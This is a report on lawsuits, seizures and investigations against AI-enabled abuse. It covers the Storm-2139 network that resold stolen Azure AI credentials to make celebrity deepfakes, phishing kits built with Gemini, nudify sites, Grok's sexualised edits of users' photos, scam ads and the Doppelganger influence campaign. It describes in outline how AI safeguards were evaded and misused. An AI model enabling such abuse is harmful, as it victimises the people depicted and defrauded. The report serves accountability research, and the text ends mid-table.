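The plaintiff must also notify the defendants, even if it doesn't know who or where they are. Federal rules let a judge approve any method of serving papers abroad unless an international agreement forbids it. In *Microsoft Corp. et al v. John Does 1-39*, the court drew on a 2002 appeals court ruling that allowed service by email on a foreign internet business with no listed street address. Microsoft has used the addresses that operators gave the internet companies they used. In the Miami case, it also published the papers online on 24 June. The defendants had 21 days from service to respond. On 7 July, the judge issued a preliminary injunction, which normally lasts until the case ends.

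If nobody responds, the court can enter a default judgment, so a plaintiff can win a John Doe suit without learning who the defendants are. In *Microsoft Corp. v. John Does 1-2*, about the Necurs botnet, the court accepted that notice by email and website was fair, although the defendants never appeared. The judge in *Microsoft Corporation v. John Does 1-8* entered judgment against eight people who were still unnamed.

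### How Microsoft found four members of Storm-2139

Storm-2139 is Microsoft's name for a network that sold access to AI services, including Microsoft's own. Its members collected customers' credentials exposed on public websites and built tools that used them. Some buyers made sexual images of celebrities without their consent. The launch cost was low because the customers whose credentials the group took paid for generating the images.

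Microsoft filed its complaint in Virginia on 19 December 2024, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024). It sued ten John Does. To bring people in Iran or Vietnam before a Virginia court, Microsoft had to connect them to the state. It argued in Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) that they had chosen web addresses ending in .org and .net, managed by companies in Reston, Virginia, and had copied images to a computer in the state. If the judge found those links insufficient, federal rules also allowed the court to consider the group's dealings with the United States as a whole. Such arguments give an American court power over a foreigner's domain name but not over the foreigner.

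The court let Microsoft seize a website that the group depended on, and the case became public on 10 January 2025. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* reports that people on channels Microsoft was watching then began to guess who the John Does were. One wrote that "Fiz", the maker of one of the tools, had revealed his real first name on two websites for programmers, and another post linked to a LinkedIn profile. Others published personal details and photographs of Microsoft's lawyers. Several suspected members then emailed the lawyers and blamed one another. An email of 11 January had the subject line "drago" and offered information about a person of that name.

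On 27 February, 70 days after its first filing, Microsoft submitted an amended complaint naming "Fiz" in Iran, "Drago" in the United Kingdom, "cg-dot" in Hong Kong and "Asakuri" in Vietnam. Microsoft had also identified two people in Illinois and Florida but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. It had traced another suspect to Austria. Four users were still known only by their aliases. Microsoft had discovered three more, apparently in Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark.

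Microsoft attributes the names to "investigation and discovery" without saying how much came from subpoenas, the seized site or the emails. The Record's *Microsoft names developers behind illicit AI tools used in celebrity deepfake scheme* reports the company's view that the disruption helped it investigate further. The order of events supports this, since the gossip and the emails followed the seizure and the unsealing. The same method would probably reveal much less about a small, disciplined group, because Storm-2139 was a loose online community whose members talked in channels that outsiders could read, and some were ready to betray others.

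Tips from suspects are also risky evidence, because people under suspicion have a reason to blame someone else. The LinkedIn profile that Microsoft published for "Fiz" had no posts or followers, and it listed a degree that normally takes two years as running from 2006 to 2026. Microsoft presumably had better evidence, such as records of who controlled the tools, but no defendant seems to have challenged it in court.

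Little has become public since then. Microsoft said in February 2025 that it was preparing to refer the case to prosecutors in the United States and abroad. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of its cases up to June 2026, mentions seized domains in this case but no arrest, judgment or payment. The list includes arrests and prison sentences in other cases, so Microsoft would probably have included any in this one, though prosecutors may still be working in secret.

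Microsoft had also asked for money. Under one copyright law, it claimed between $200 and $2,500 for each of at least 2,500 violations, or $500,000 to $6.25 million. It made a similar claim for trafficking in the tools and asked for triple damages under the racketeering law.

Microsoft first stopped the abuse of its service three months before it went to court. According to the complaint, the group would have kept using the stolen credentials after September 2024 if Microsoft had not cancelled and replaced them. The lawsuit led to the seizure of the website and, most importantly, to the names of operators.

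### Lighthouse closes within days

Google's first target sold a much larger service called Lighthouse, a kit for building fake websites with more than 600 templates that imitated over 400 organisations. Customers texted people about an unpaid road toll or a missed parcel and sent them to one of these sites. According to Krebs on Security (2025), when a victim typed in a card number, the site tried to add the card to a mobile wallet on the scammer's phone. The bank then sent the victim a one-time code. If the victim entered the code on the site, the scammer could pay with the card in shops.

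Google sued 25 John Does in New York on 12 November 2025, under racketeering, trademark and anti-hacking laws. It alleged that Lighthouse had harmed more than a million people in over 120 countries. That week, the operators told customers that their cloud server "has been blocked due to malicious complaints", and Google announced that the service had shut down.

Researchers outside Google saw a partial disruption. CyberScoop's *Google, researchers see signs that Lighthouse text scammers disrupted after lawsuit* reports that the security company Silent Push confirmed that all the Lighthouse channels it had tracked on the messaging app Telegram were gone. But Silent Push was still following many active websites that ran on Lighthouse code. Another company, SecAlliance, found that several domains linked to Lighthouse no longer worked. Google's action is the likely cause, given the timing, but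 a hosting company can block a server after an ordinary complaint, without a judge's order, so it isn't clear how much of the effect required a lawsuit.

Ford Merrill of SecAlliance expected the operators to delete their channels, disappear for a while and perhaps return under another name. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Files Lawsuit to Dismantle 'Lighthouse' Smishing Kit*, Google judged that a lasting shutdown would need long-term effort because the group could rebuild with few resources.

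There seems to be no later count of Lighthouse sites, so how long that disruption lasted is unknown. The wider trade either recovered or never slowed. In April 2026, five months after the suit, the security company urlscan described a sharp rise in activity from Chinese-language phishing services (*Chinese backed phishing services*, 2026). Lighthouse may have stayed closed while its customers moved to competitors.

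### Outsider and the link to Lighthouse

Outsider was one of those competitors. Swift's *Google brings first US suit over abuse of its AI products* (2026) reports that criminals could subscribe for as little as $88 a week. Google filed its suit on 12 June 2026, alleging that members had encouraged one another to use Gemini, its AI model, to write the code for scam sites. According to Claims Journal's *Scammers Used Gemini AI to Help Build Spam Messages, Google Says* (2026), Google alleged that the operation involved 9,000 fake websites, more than a million web addresses, and 2.5 million texts to Android phones in two weeks of May.

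Researchers place both Lighthouse and Outsider in the Smishing Triad, a loose collection of Chinese-language groups that send phishing texts, but the public evidence does not show that one became the other. Outsider had been running since July 2023, more than two years before Google sued Lighthouse, so it wasn't a new name for the closed service, though it may have gained some of Lighthouse's customers. The security company Group-IB counted more than 100,000 Outsider pages between December 2025 and May 2026, the six months after Lighthouse closed, but there is no earlier count to show whether Outsider had grown.

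Unlike the Lighthouse suit, this one coincided with a police operation. CyberScoop's *FBI takes down massive China-based cybercrime network that caused $1.9B in losses* reports that the FBI seized the domains of Outsider's main servers, an online shop, thousands of other domains and about $100,000 from its payment wallets. Agents also used the group's Telegram bot to get information about its customers, which could lead to other suspects. Law360's *Google Gets Judge To Block 'Outsider Enterprise' Phishing* reports that a New York judge barred the group in late June from using Gemini and other AI tools for its scams. The group is unlikely to obey the order, since its members already break the law for a living, and Google could close their accounts without it.

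The $100,000 the FBI seized from the seller's wallets equals about half a cent for every $100 of the estimated $1.9 billion in losses. But most of the stolen money presumably went to Outsider's customers. Group-IB saw more than 230 active buyers. If each paid the minimum price every week, the seller took in about $20,000 a week, so the FBI seized roughly five weeks' income.

Outsider was still active three weeks after the operation, when Group-IB researchers received a text that led to an Outsider site posing as Singapore's transport authority. Infosecurity Magazine's *Outsider Phishing Kit Survives Takedown With 700 New Pages* repeats Group-IB's main finding, from September 2026, that more than 700 new pages appeared within a month of the lawsuit.

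That figure also suggests that the operation shrank. The earlier rate of 100,000 pages in six months is nearly 17,000 a month, so 700 would be a fall of about 96%. However, Group-IB uses the number 700 for new domains as well as new pages, and one domain can hold many pages. It had linked more than 10,000 domains to Outsider before the operation. If those also appeared over six months, which Group-IB does not specify, the normal rate was about 1,700 a month and the fall was nearer 60%. Either would be a substantial disruption for at least a month. However, the count would miss sites that had changed enough to escape Group-IB's detection, and it doesn't separate the effect of the FBI's seizures from that of Google's suit.

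Group-IB can recognise an Outsider site by a distinctive file name, much as investigators once linked domains through a repeated name in the ownership records. This connects thousands of sites to one kit, and the kit to a seller who calls himself ChenLun, but it doesn't give his real name. Google did not know the operators' names when it sued, although it runs Gemini and presumably has records of the accounts that used it. A company can learn little about a user from an account opened with a false name and a rented phone number, even if it hosts the account.

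### Names, arrests and money

Two other Microsoft cases got further than Storm-2139, and they help to explain what a lawsuit contributes:

| Target and date of action | People identified | Arrests or sentences announced | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake ONNX, phishing kits, November 2024 | One named in the suit | Prison terms of two to three years in Egypt, February 2026 | Fines of about $30,000 imposed |
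| Storm-2139, December 2024 | Four named after ten weeks | None | None reported |
| RaccoonO365, phishing kits, September 2025 | Alleged leader | Arrests in Nigeria, December 2025 | None reported |
| Lighthouse, November 2025 | None | None | None reported |
| Outsider, June 2026 | None | None | About $100,000 seized by the FBI |

The order in the Fake ONNX case already named Abanoub Nady, known online as "MRxC0DER", when the court made it public, according to Microsoft's law firm, Crowell & Moring. Microsoft had also identified the alleged leader of RaccoonO365 by the time it announced the seizure of that group's domains. The most important names therefore probably came from earlier investigation rather than from records obtained during the lawsuits. Police in Egypt and Nigeria then pursued criminal cases, which an American civil court can't do. In the Egyptian case, the sentence came 15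 months after the order became public.

The Storm-2139 case is the better example of a suit that helped with attribution. Seventy days is fast compared with the roughly ten months that a single request to a foreign government has typically taken. But Microsoft and its lawyers had spent months on the investigation, and the company has not published what it cost or how long attribution would have taken without the suit. One success also can't establish an average, especially when the unnamed defendants in other cases count as failed attempts.

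Location probably matters a great deal, since no arrests have followed in the two cases against operators who seem to live in China. But it doesn't explain everything, because one of the people named in the Storm-2139 case appeared to live in Britain, whose police work closely with the FBI.

Civil damages have added little. Courthouse News' *Microsoft Gets $750,000 in Malware Suit* reports a judgment against two men Microsoft sued in 2014. But a judgment, like Steve Kramer's fine, may go unpaid.

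Seized services often come back. Microsoft, Europol and several police forces seized 330 domains from Tycoon 2FA, another phishing service, in early 2026, and Infosecurity Magazine later reported that the service had resumed. Schneier (2026), in *Google Is Suing Chinese Scammers Who Are Using Gemini*, doubted that the Outsider suit would have any effect. Group-IB's figures suggest that it did have some effect in the first month, but nothing published so far shows that a lawsuit of this kind has reduced phishing overall.

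Microsoft has made repeat seizures cheaper. In some cases, a court-appointed monitor can approve action against new domains as the operators set them up, so Microsoft doesn't need to start again each time. One such monitor oversaw a case against Chinese hackers from December 2021 until June 2025. The arrangement also raises the operators' costs, but it doesn't identify anyone.

Microsoft also says that in the Amadey and StealC case, its staff used AI tools such as Copilot to find connections between the two programs in minutes rather than hours or days. Finding such connections is part of attribution, and AI should be good at it. But Microsoft sells Copilot and has not published a measured comparison. The connections also led to shared servers rather than people, and the defendants were still identified only as John Does 1 to 5.

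### Who can afford to sue

The fee for filing a federal lawsuit is a few hundred dollars, a small part of the total cost. Microsoft has had a unit working on such cases since at least 2008. On the first day of the Miami case, three lawyers from outside the court's district asked for permission to appear, and Microsoft filed motions on secrecy, electronic service and early access to records. Before that, somebody had to collect the technical evidence. Microsoft could use its own logs to see how Storm-2139 had reached its computers, but an ordinary victim has only a text message and a bank statement.

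The law also favours large plaintiffs. To sue under the main American anti-hacking law, Microsoft relied on having lost at least $5,000 in one year, a threshold it easily met by counting its staff's and lawyers' time. Someone who had lost $200 could not meet it alone. Trademark claims belong to the brand's owner. Google had good grounds to sue because its logos appeared on at least a quarter of the Lighthouse templates, but a kit that imitated only a small town's parking office might never attract a plaintiff who could pay for the case. Victims who do sue can target the company that made the AI tool, which they can at least locate, instead of the unnamed operators.

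One advantage of this concentration is that a company with hundreds of millions of customers may find an investigation worth its cost when no single victim would. Microsoft estimates that Tycoon 2FA had 96,000 victims, about 55,000 of them Microsoft customers, so shutting the service down also protected people who weren't its customers. Microsoft's evidence may also reduce the work police have to do, as long as they have time to use it.

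However, the companies choose which cases to bring, and their interests differ from the public's. A company has good reason to stop the abuse of its brand or computers but less reason to pay for years of work towards a trial, because disrupting the operation gives it most of what it needs. A prosecutor might choose a smaller group that had ruined more people, or spend longer finding out who was in charge.

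### A court that hears only one side

A judge has to approve every seizure, but at the start the judge sees only the plaintiff's evidence. Microsoft's 2014 action against No-IP shows how this can harm innocent users. No-IP, a service run by the American company Vitalwerks, gives a fixed web name to computers whose internet addresses keep changing. Criminals and many ordinary people used it. Microsoft obtained control of No-IP's domains without warning the company, in an effort to reach some 2,000 abusive sites, and about four million names stopped working, according to Krebs on Security (2014). In comments on the article, paying customers complained that their own services had gone down.

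Secrecy was a poor choice in that case because Vitalwerks was a known company that could have answered questions and removed the abusive names itself. A secret hearing is much easier to justify against someone like ChenLun, who could move his servers within hours. The New York order of May 2026 was far narrower than the No-IP seizure, covering one domain and the preservation of certain rented computers. The court could also point to an earlier remedy that had failed.

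Another problem with default judgments is that a court may accept claims nobody has contested. Merrill suggested that Google could take a judgment against Lighthouse to Alibaba and Tencent, the Chinese companies that hosted most of the phishing sites, and threaten to add them to the case if they did not act. This might achieve more than seizing domains one by one, since replacing a large hosting company is harder than buying a new domain. But it would also let a private company pressure a competitor with findings no opponent had tested. A court could reduce this risk by hearing the hosting company before issuing an order against it.

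The risk is greater for a person than for a domain. If Microsoft wrongly named somebody in Vietnam, that person would have to find and pay an American lawyer to dispute the accusation, which would remain online in the meantime. Microsoft publicly accused four people abroad, whom American police would find harder to arrest, but it was more careful with the two American suspects. It kept their names out of the complaint and dropped its claims against the one in Illinois, to avoid complicating a criminal case. In a criminal court, that person would have a defence lawyer and the government would have to prove its case.

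## Collective and public lawsuits against the makers of AI tools

Few victims have server logs like Microsoft's or lawyers like Google's. A woman who finds a fake nude picture of herself online often can't tell who made it or with which tool, and a man who has lost $49 to a fake shop may know only the shop's false name. Some victims, and some public officials, now sue the company whose tool made the picture or whose platform carried the advertisement. Other victims sue everyone they can find. Axios' *Arizona women's deepfake lawsuit targets AI porn industry* (2026) describes three women who sued several men and several companies.

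A company is easier to find than an anonymous user and more likely to have money. Suing it also lets victims share costs. In a class action, one or a few people sue on behalf of everyone with the same complaint, if a judge agrees that the claims are similar enough. If lawyers and investigators cost $2 million, that is about 40,000 times one victim's loss of $49, but only $4 each when split among 500,000 victims. Those victims may have lost their money to thousands of different scammers, and grouping them by scammer would take a lot of attribution work. If they all saw the advertisements on one platform, they can sue the platform together without that work. In a public suit, a city or state sues at taxpayers' expense, and no victim has to come forward.

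### San Francisco and the nudify websites

"Nudify" websites use AI to turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. In August 2024 San Francisco's City Attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 of the most visited sites. The San Francisco City Attorney's *Complaint* (2024) put their combined traffic at over 200 million visits in six months. The sites were based in Estonia, Serbia, the United Kingdom and elsewhere, according to Fortune (2024).

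A victim would have struggled to bring this case. In the Los Angeles Times' *AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney’s lawsuit* (2024), Chiu's deputy, Yvonne Meré, said that the images carry no mark linking them to the website that made them. The city sued over the service each site offered, so it did not have to match images to websites.

It did have to find the owners, some of whom had hidden their identities. Investigators contacted companies that the sites relied on for search traffic or payments, as ABC7 News' *SF shuts down 10 of the world's most-visited websites using AI* reports. In March 2025, seven months after the first filing, the city named owners who had previously been unknown and added more websites. Chiu gave most of these later figures in an interview with Mantzarlis (2026), in *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22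 AI nudifiers*:

| San Francisco's action, February 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Websites in the original suit | 16 |
| Websites in the suit after additions | 22 |
| Original websites shut down, at least in California | 11 |
| Defendants who had received the court papers | 8 |
| Defendants who had settled | 2 |
| Defendants facing an expected default judgment | At least 3 |
| Defendants the city was still trying to serve | 1 |

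Briver LLC, one of the two defendants that settled, agreed to pay $100,000 and never to run such a site again (San Francisco City Attorney, *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography*, 2025). The other, Richard Tang, developed a tool called Deepnude. He had at first argued that the tool was protected speech and invoked Section 230, the American law that shields websites from liability for what other people post (Particle.news, *San Francisco Wins Settlement in AI Deepfake Porn Lawsuit*).

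The suit identified anonymous website operators, closed services and got at least one company to agree to pay, which is more than most of the Microsoft and Google suits achieved. The users who made the pictures are still unknown, however, and some of the closed sites may still work outside California. Some domain registrars and registries helped take sites down, so it isn't clear how many closures needed a lawsuit. Two of the companies facing default judgments have names ending in "OÜ", the Estonian form of limited company, so the city may have to collect any penalties abroad. The city has not published what the case cost.

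### ClothOff and its distant operators

In October 2025 a 17-year-old from New Jersey sued the makers of ClothOff, another nudify tool. She says a classmate used it in 2023 on an Instagram photograph of her at the beach. She knew who the classmate was and had already sued him, at first to learn what had happened and which pictures he had used. But her claims relied partly on federal child pornography law, and people involved invoked their constitutional right not to incriminate themselves. Her lawyer, Shane Vogt, told Indicator that it then became extremely difficult to get information out of anybody.

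The makers of the tool were harder to reach. The defendants are a company registered in the British Virgin Islands and two developers who, according to New Jersey 101.5, apparently live in Minsk, Belarus. *The Guardian* had linked the two to ClothOff in its own investigation, so a newspaper had already paid for much of the work of identifying them. TechCrunch's *A New Jersey lawsuit shows how hard it is to fight deepfake* reports that even finding the defendants has been a challenge. A court might allow notice by email, as courts have for Microsoft, but a judgment would still be hard to enforce in Minsk.

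The plaintiff wants the court to make ClothOff's owners delete all the images and shut the tool down. Both major app stores had already removed ClothOff and most social platforms had banned it, but people could still use it on the web and through Telegram. ClothOff denies that anyone can use it to make sexual images of children. The suit seems to have led to no ruling, closure or payment so far. If it reaches the exchange of evidence, it could still help with attribution, because the plaintiff alleges that several other nudify services run on ClothOff's software. A Yale Law School clinic is helping to bring the case, which spares her some of the costs that members of a class action would share.

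Sometimes victims can identify the people who used an AI tool but not the company that made it. In June 2026, more than a dozen parents and their daughters sued a Pennsylvania private school and several AI companies they could not yet name. Law360's *Pa. School, AI Cos. Sued Over Deepfakes Of Female Students* reports that they allege male students made hundreds of explicit images of at least 59 girls.

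### The lawsuits over Grok

xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, could be identified without a search. Elon Musk merged it into SpaceX in February 2026 and renamed it SpaceXAI in July. Grok works inside his social network, X, where a user could reply to somebody's photograph with an instruction such as "Remove her clothes" and Grok would post the result publicly. According to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit Over Deepfake*, the company opened image generation to all X users in December 2025 and restricted it again on 8 January.

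A South Carolina woman posted a fully clothed photograph of herself on 2 January and found the next day that Grok had altered it to show her in a revealing bikini (Hendrix, 2026, *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok 'Undressing' Controversy*). She filed a proposed class action in California on 23 January. According to ABA Journal, her complaint alleges that Grok produced 4.4 million images in nine days and that 41% to 65% of them were sexualised, which would be 1.8 to 2.9 million images.

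Three more people have joined her, including a man who had posted a shirtless photograph. Another of the four, who had not posted anything on X, learned in February that police had arrested her father on charges related to child abuse images. She alleges that he had used Grok to alter pictures of her as a minor.

The known rulings are procedural and don't decide whether xAI is liable. On 30 July 2026 the judge refused to make the plaintiffs reveal their names, finding that their fears of harm and retaliation were reasonable (Kim (2026), in *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*). Without this protection, a victim would have to publicly link her name to the pictures in order to sue, which might hurt her more than the legal fees. The decision makes it easier to sue but doesn't help find the users.

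In September the judge also declined to pause the case or move it to Texas, the venue X's terms set for user lawsuits, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. A New York judge, however, ordered another woman's suit moved to Texas and in July refused to delay the transfer (Mealey's, *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images*, 2026).

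*Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (Huo, 2026) reports that new plaintiffs joined a class action against SpaceXAI and Stability AI, which makes image generators. They say that people used the companies' tools to make explicit images of them as children. In November, Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies, alleging that they had misled consumers about Grok's safeguards. Oregon also argues that offering Grok without adequate safeguards was itself unlawful (Popular AI, 2026, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*).

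None of these suits seems to have identified an anonymous user or made xAI pay. They did not prompt the restriction of 8 January either, since xAI imposed it 15 days before the first class complaint. One allegation, however, concerns the tracing of users. American companies report child abuse images to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which passes the reports to police. Lieff Cabraser, a law firm for the plaintiffs in one suit, alleges that the center found police could not act on 90% of xAI's reports because the company had left out information about its users. No court has tested that figure, but if it is right, a settlement that made xAI include the information would make its users much easier to trace.

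xAI has gone after at least one user itself. In July it sued a man who, it says, had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children, according to Moon (2026), in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*. Police or a victim may have found him first, so the case is weak evidence that xAI can readily identify its users.

### Scam advertisements and Section 230

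The law professor Eric Goldman (2024) points out in *Ninth Circuit Does More Damage to Section 230* that Section 230 has long protected platforms against claims over other people's scam advertisements. *Calise v. Meta*, which began in 2021, seems to be the class action that has got furthest against this defence. Christopher Calise lost about $49 trying to buy a car-engine kit advertised on Facebook, according to MediaPost's *Meta Urges Appeals Court To Throw Out Suit Over Scam Ads*. When he complained, Facebook removed the advertiser, who came back under another name.

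Calise and his fellow plaintiffs avoided Section 230 by relying on a contract, Facebook's terms, which said that Meta would "take appropriate action" if it learned of harmful conduct. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that such a promise could create a duty separate from Meta's role as a publisher. In September 2025 the trial judge let the contract claim go ahead. He also refused to apply the terms' limit on damages, because it would leave nobody with a reason to sue.

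Meta then obtained permission to seek an early appeal. It argues that its terms warn users that Meta may remove their posts, but do not commit it to "the impossible task" of keeping all misleading content from users (MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026)). Tech Justice Law's *Brief of Amici Curiae in Calise v. Meta* (2026), which several consumer groups joined, replies that Meta chose the word "will" and should do what it promised. The appeals court does not seem to have ruled. After five years, the case has not publicly identified a scammer or made Meta pay.

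Other plaintiffs have done worse. In March 2026 a judge dismissed a class action over advertisements that impersonated financial professionals, because the plaintiffs had not alleged that Meta helped create the advertisements (Eslinger, 2026, *Meta Gets Class Suit Over Scam Investment Ads Axed, For Now*). In June another class action failed because federal securities law barred its claims. In October the Ninth Circuit applied Section 230 to a different contract claim, brought by a news site whose account Meta had cancelled (Law360, *9th Circ. Backs Meta In Publisher's Appeal Over Account Ban*). Even if Calise wins, Meta could promise less in future terms.

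Section 230 may protect AI companies less well because it covers material that somebody else supplies, whereas Grok made the pictures and posted them itself. A suit by three Tennessee teenagers could test this question, according to *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* (Miller, 2026).

### Should toolmakers pay?

The argument for liability comes from the economics of accidents. The cost of a harm should fall on whoever can prevent it most cheaply, because they will then prevent it whenever that costs less than the harm. If each user made ten of the 1.8 million sexualised Grok images in the lower figure, and tracing a user cost $500, finding all 180,000 users would cost $90 million, and the images would already be public. xAI could restrict the feature with one decision. A company that earns money from a tool but pays nothing for the damage has little financial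 reason to make that decision early.

Critics reply that liability also punishes lawful tools. Since 1 August 2026, a Minnesota law has banned services that let people "nudify" images, with fines of up to $500,000, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps*. In Techdirt's *nudification*, Mike Masnick objects that the law counts the inner thigh as an intimate part and applies even to images made with consent, so it could cover a picture that a woman requested of herself. A judge denied xAI's request to block the law, but Masnick criticizes the judge for relying on xAI's delay of almost three months in suing, which leaves the free speech question open. Companies that face a large fine for each abusive image, but no fine for refusing a harmless one, will refuse many harmless requests.

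This objection is strong against a broad law but weak against San Francisco's suit, where one of the websites advertised itself as a way to get a woman's "nudes" without dating her. ClothOff has compared criticism of it to early reactions to Photoshop, but Photoshop's main purpose is not to undress people. For general tools, liability would be fairer if it depended on whether the company ignored a cheap safeguard or a known abuse. Goldman makes a similar objection for platforms in *Court Fetishizes Facebook’s TOS Statement That It Takes “Appropriate” Content Moderation Actions*, arguing that every self-service advertising system will carry some scams, so Meta could end up paying for all of them. But the plaintiffs allege that Meta courts scam advertisers and tells staff to ignore known scam accounts, which would be worse than an occasional failure.

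The other main objection, which is mostly true, is that suing a toolmaker does nothing to the abuser. His chance of being penalized stays the same, and he can move to another website or run a free model on his own computer. San Francisco's lawyers say nudify operators themselves used open-source models. Once a developer has released such a model, it can't recall the copies.

Punishing users leaves the tool available. In the summer of 2024, a Spanish juvenile court sentenced 15 pupils to a year's probation over AI-made nudes of their classmates, and Fortune found that the tool they had used was still easy to reach that August. Closing a website at least removes the easiest option, and many teenagers who would upload a photograph to one would not install and run a model at home.

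Making companies liable for missing records, as well as missing safeguards, could also help catch abusers. A company that left user details out of its reports of illegal images would then pay more than one that included them. But companies would also have a reason to keep more information about honest users, and an abuser who signed up with a false name and a rented phone number might still escape.

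## Russian influence operations and the work of exposing them

An influence operation is an attempt to change what people believe or how they vote while hiding who is behind it. Someone who reads an invented news story usually loses no money and may never learn that it was false, so victims rarely sue. That leaves researchers, journalists, platforms and governments to expose these operations.

Doppelganger, which began in 2022 after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, is among the best documented Russian influence operations. Its operators copied the websites of newspapers such as *Der Spiegel*, *Le Monde* and *The Washington Post* at slightly different addresses, such as washingtonpost.pm. The copies carried invented articles under the names of real journalists, and their menus linked to the real sites. Fake accounts posing as local people then posted links to the articles.

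The fullest official account is the U.S. Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of Seizure Warrant* (2024), in which an FBI agent asked a court to let the government seize 32 domains. The agent attributed the copied newspapers to two Moscow companies, the Social Design Agency (SDA) and Structura. A third organisation, ANO Dialog, ran news brands the campaign had invented.

### What the Social Design Agency produced

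The SDA measured its work by volume. In a leaked report described by VSquare, a Central European investigative news site, the agency claimed 33.9 million comments in the first four months of 2024, plus 39,899 other items, including 4,641 videos and 2,516 memes and graphics. Its records list eight "commentators" and one operator of a bot farm, a collection of accounts that software controls. Each commentator would have had to write about 35,000 comments a day to reach that total, so if the comments existed, software posted nearly all of them.

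The agency had good reason to exaggerate to the people who paid it. One of its plans set a target of 60,000 comments a month for France and Germany together, but the total it claimed works out to about 8.5 million a month. Still, the operation was large. Analysts working for the German foreign ministry found more than 50,000 fake accounts on X, which posted over a million messages in German in the four weeks to 20 January 2024. *Der Spiegel* published that count, and the SDA kept the article in its files.

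Much of this was cheap. Verified X accounts cost 10 cents on average, so 50,000 would cost about $5,000. The operators paid $42.90 for one domain and $14.48 for three others. They also bought accounts from OpenAI and used them to write and edit articles and comments. Translation cost more, and the FBI found at least 27 invoices for it, worth thousands of dollars.

Wages were probably the largest expense. In May 2026 Britain imposed sanctions on 49 people who worked for the SDA, including writers, translators and video makers, according to *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal ‘Cognitive Strikes’ on the West* (Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky, 2026). If all 49 worked full time at $5.47 an hour, the Russian wage used in the phishing calculation, their pay would come to about $540,000 a year. This estimate is rough because the list may omit some staff and experienced propagandists may earn more. It also excludes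 the advertising that the SDA bought from Meta, which CheckFirst's *Influence by Design* (2025) describes.

### From fake newspapers to two Moscow companies

Outsiders named the companies fairly quickly. EU DisinfoLab and Meta published detailed reports on the campaign in September 2022, and Meta named Structura and the SDA that December. VIGINUM, a French government agency that monitors foreign interference online, added technical evidence in 2023, including that the administrators' login page of a pro-Russian "fact-checking" site redirected to a domain connected with Reliable Recent News (RRN), one of the campaign's invented brands. The EU imposed sanctions that July, and the US Treasury followed in March 2024. Journalists investigated the people involved, and VOA (2024) searched Russian state databases and business records for information about the background of the SDA's head, Ilya Gambashidze.

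The FBI could also demand records from American companies. Registrars' files showed that four false identities had leased most of the copied newspaper domains. They mostly logged in during Moscow business hours, and one of them hid behind at least three layers of rented servers. Some had paid in cryptocurrency, which the FBI traced to a middleman's account at an exchange. He had shown Russian identity documents. When American investigators interviewed him in March 2024, he said he moved money for strangers and didn't know where it came from.

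The operators were more careless elsewhere. The person who registered RRN's first domain gave a Moscow address, and the phone number on the linked Google account matched one on her applications for American visas. Cookies, the small files that websites store in a browser, linked another invented brand's email account to an SDA employee's email address, which suggests that someone used both on the same device. OpenAI's records led the FBI to five email addresses, one of which shared cookies with RRN's account. Another shared cookies with 37 addresses, almost all named after Doppelganger sites.

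The SDA's own documents were the strongest evidence. File names on its translation invoices matched headlines on the fake *Washington Post* and Fox News sites. The agency also kept a list of 15 Western publications about Doppelganger under the title "Countermeasures by foreign agencies and organizations", which strongly suggests that it considered the campaign its own.

Naming the companies therefore took about three months from the first detailed reports, and publicly documenting who directed them took two years. Nobody has published the cost of any of this work, which involved several research groups, newsrooms and platforms, and at least three governments.

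### How a state differs from a suspect

To blame a state, an investigator has to show that officials gave the orders. A company's Moscow address doesn't prove this, because a public relations firm may have private clients or act on its own initiative. Hiring a contractor makes it easier for the government to deny involvement, and the contractor can deny it too. Gambashidze told a relative in the United States that "what they say about me is not completely true".

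His own notes from April 2022 to April 2023 undermine the denial. They relate to at least 20 meetings at the Russian Presidential Administration, and in several of them someone with the initials "SVK" approves or rejects propaganda ideas. The FBI concluded that this was Sergei Vladilenovich Kiriyenko, the administration's first deputy chief of staff. Laine and colleagues also describe messages from the 2026 leak in which an official, apparently Sofia Zakharova, told colleagues that she was waiting for SVK's approval. After the earlier leak, she had demanded to know why anyone took notes at closed meetings.

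A court can test the evidence against a person, but a government may judge another state on evidence it can't reveal, such as an intercepted call or an informant. The FBI agent wrote only that investigators had obtained the SDA's files lawfully, before June 2024. Readers would have had to take much of this on trust if an anonymous source had not also given European journalists SDA documents, some of which matched the FBI's. *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations*, by Smith, Pamment and colleagues, tests a framework for weighing such evidence on real cases, and a shared method like this helps, but it can't replace a document that only an insider could supply.

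The later leak also shows how long it can take to attribute a single story. Fact-checkers disproved a claim that President Zelenskyy had bought his mother an apartment in Dubai, but leaked documents did not connect it to the SDA until the next year, according to RFE/RL's *Kremlin-Backed Disinformation Unit Tied To Zelenskyy Dubai Apartment Hoax*. Even after a story is attributed, the chain of command may be complicated. *Recent Social Design Agency leak points to Storm-1516 coordination*, from the newsletter gnidaproject, argues that the files connect another Russian operation, Storm-1516, to the Presidential Administration and perhaps to military intelligence.

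Russia will not extradite people for work its own officials ordered, so the usual penalties are exposure, the removal of accounts, and financial sanctions, which freeze a person's assets and bar others from doing business with them. Sanctions also gave the FBI grounds to ask a judge for Doppelganger's domains. Once the people behind Doppelganger were on the American sanctions list, buying a domain for them from an American company without a licence was illegal, and the FBI could treat small payments from abroad as money laundering.

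### What happened after each response

| Response | Later activity |
|---|---|
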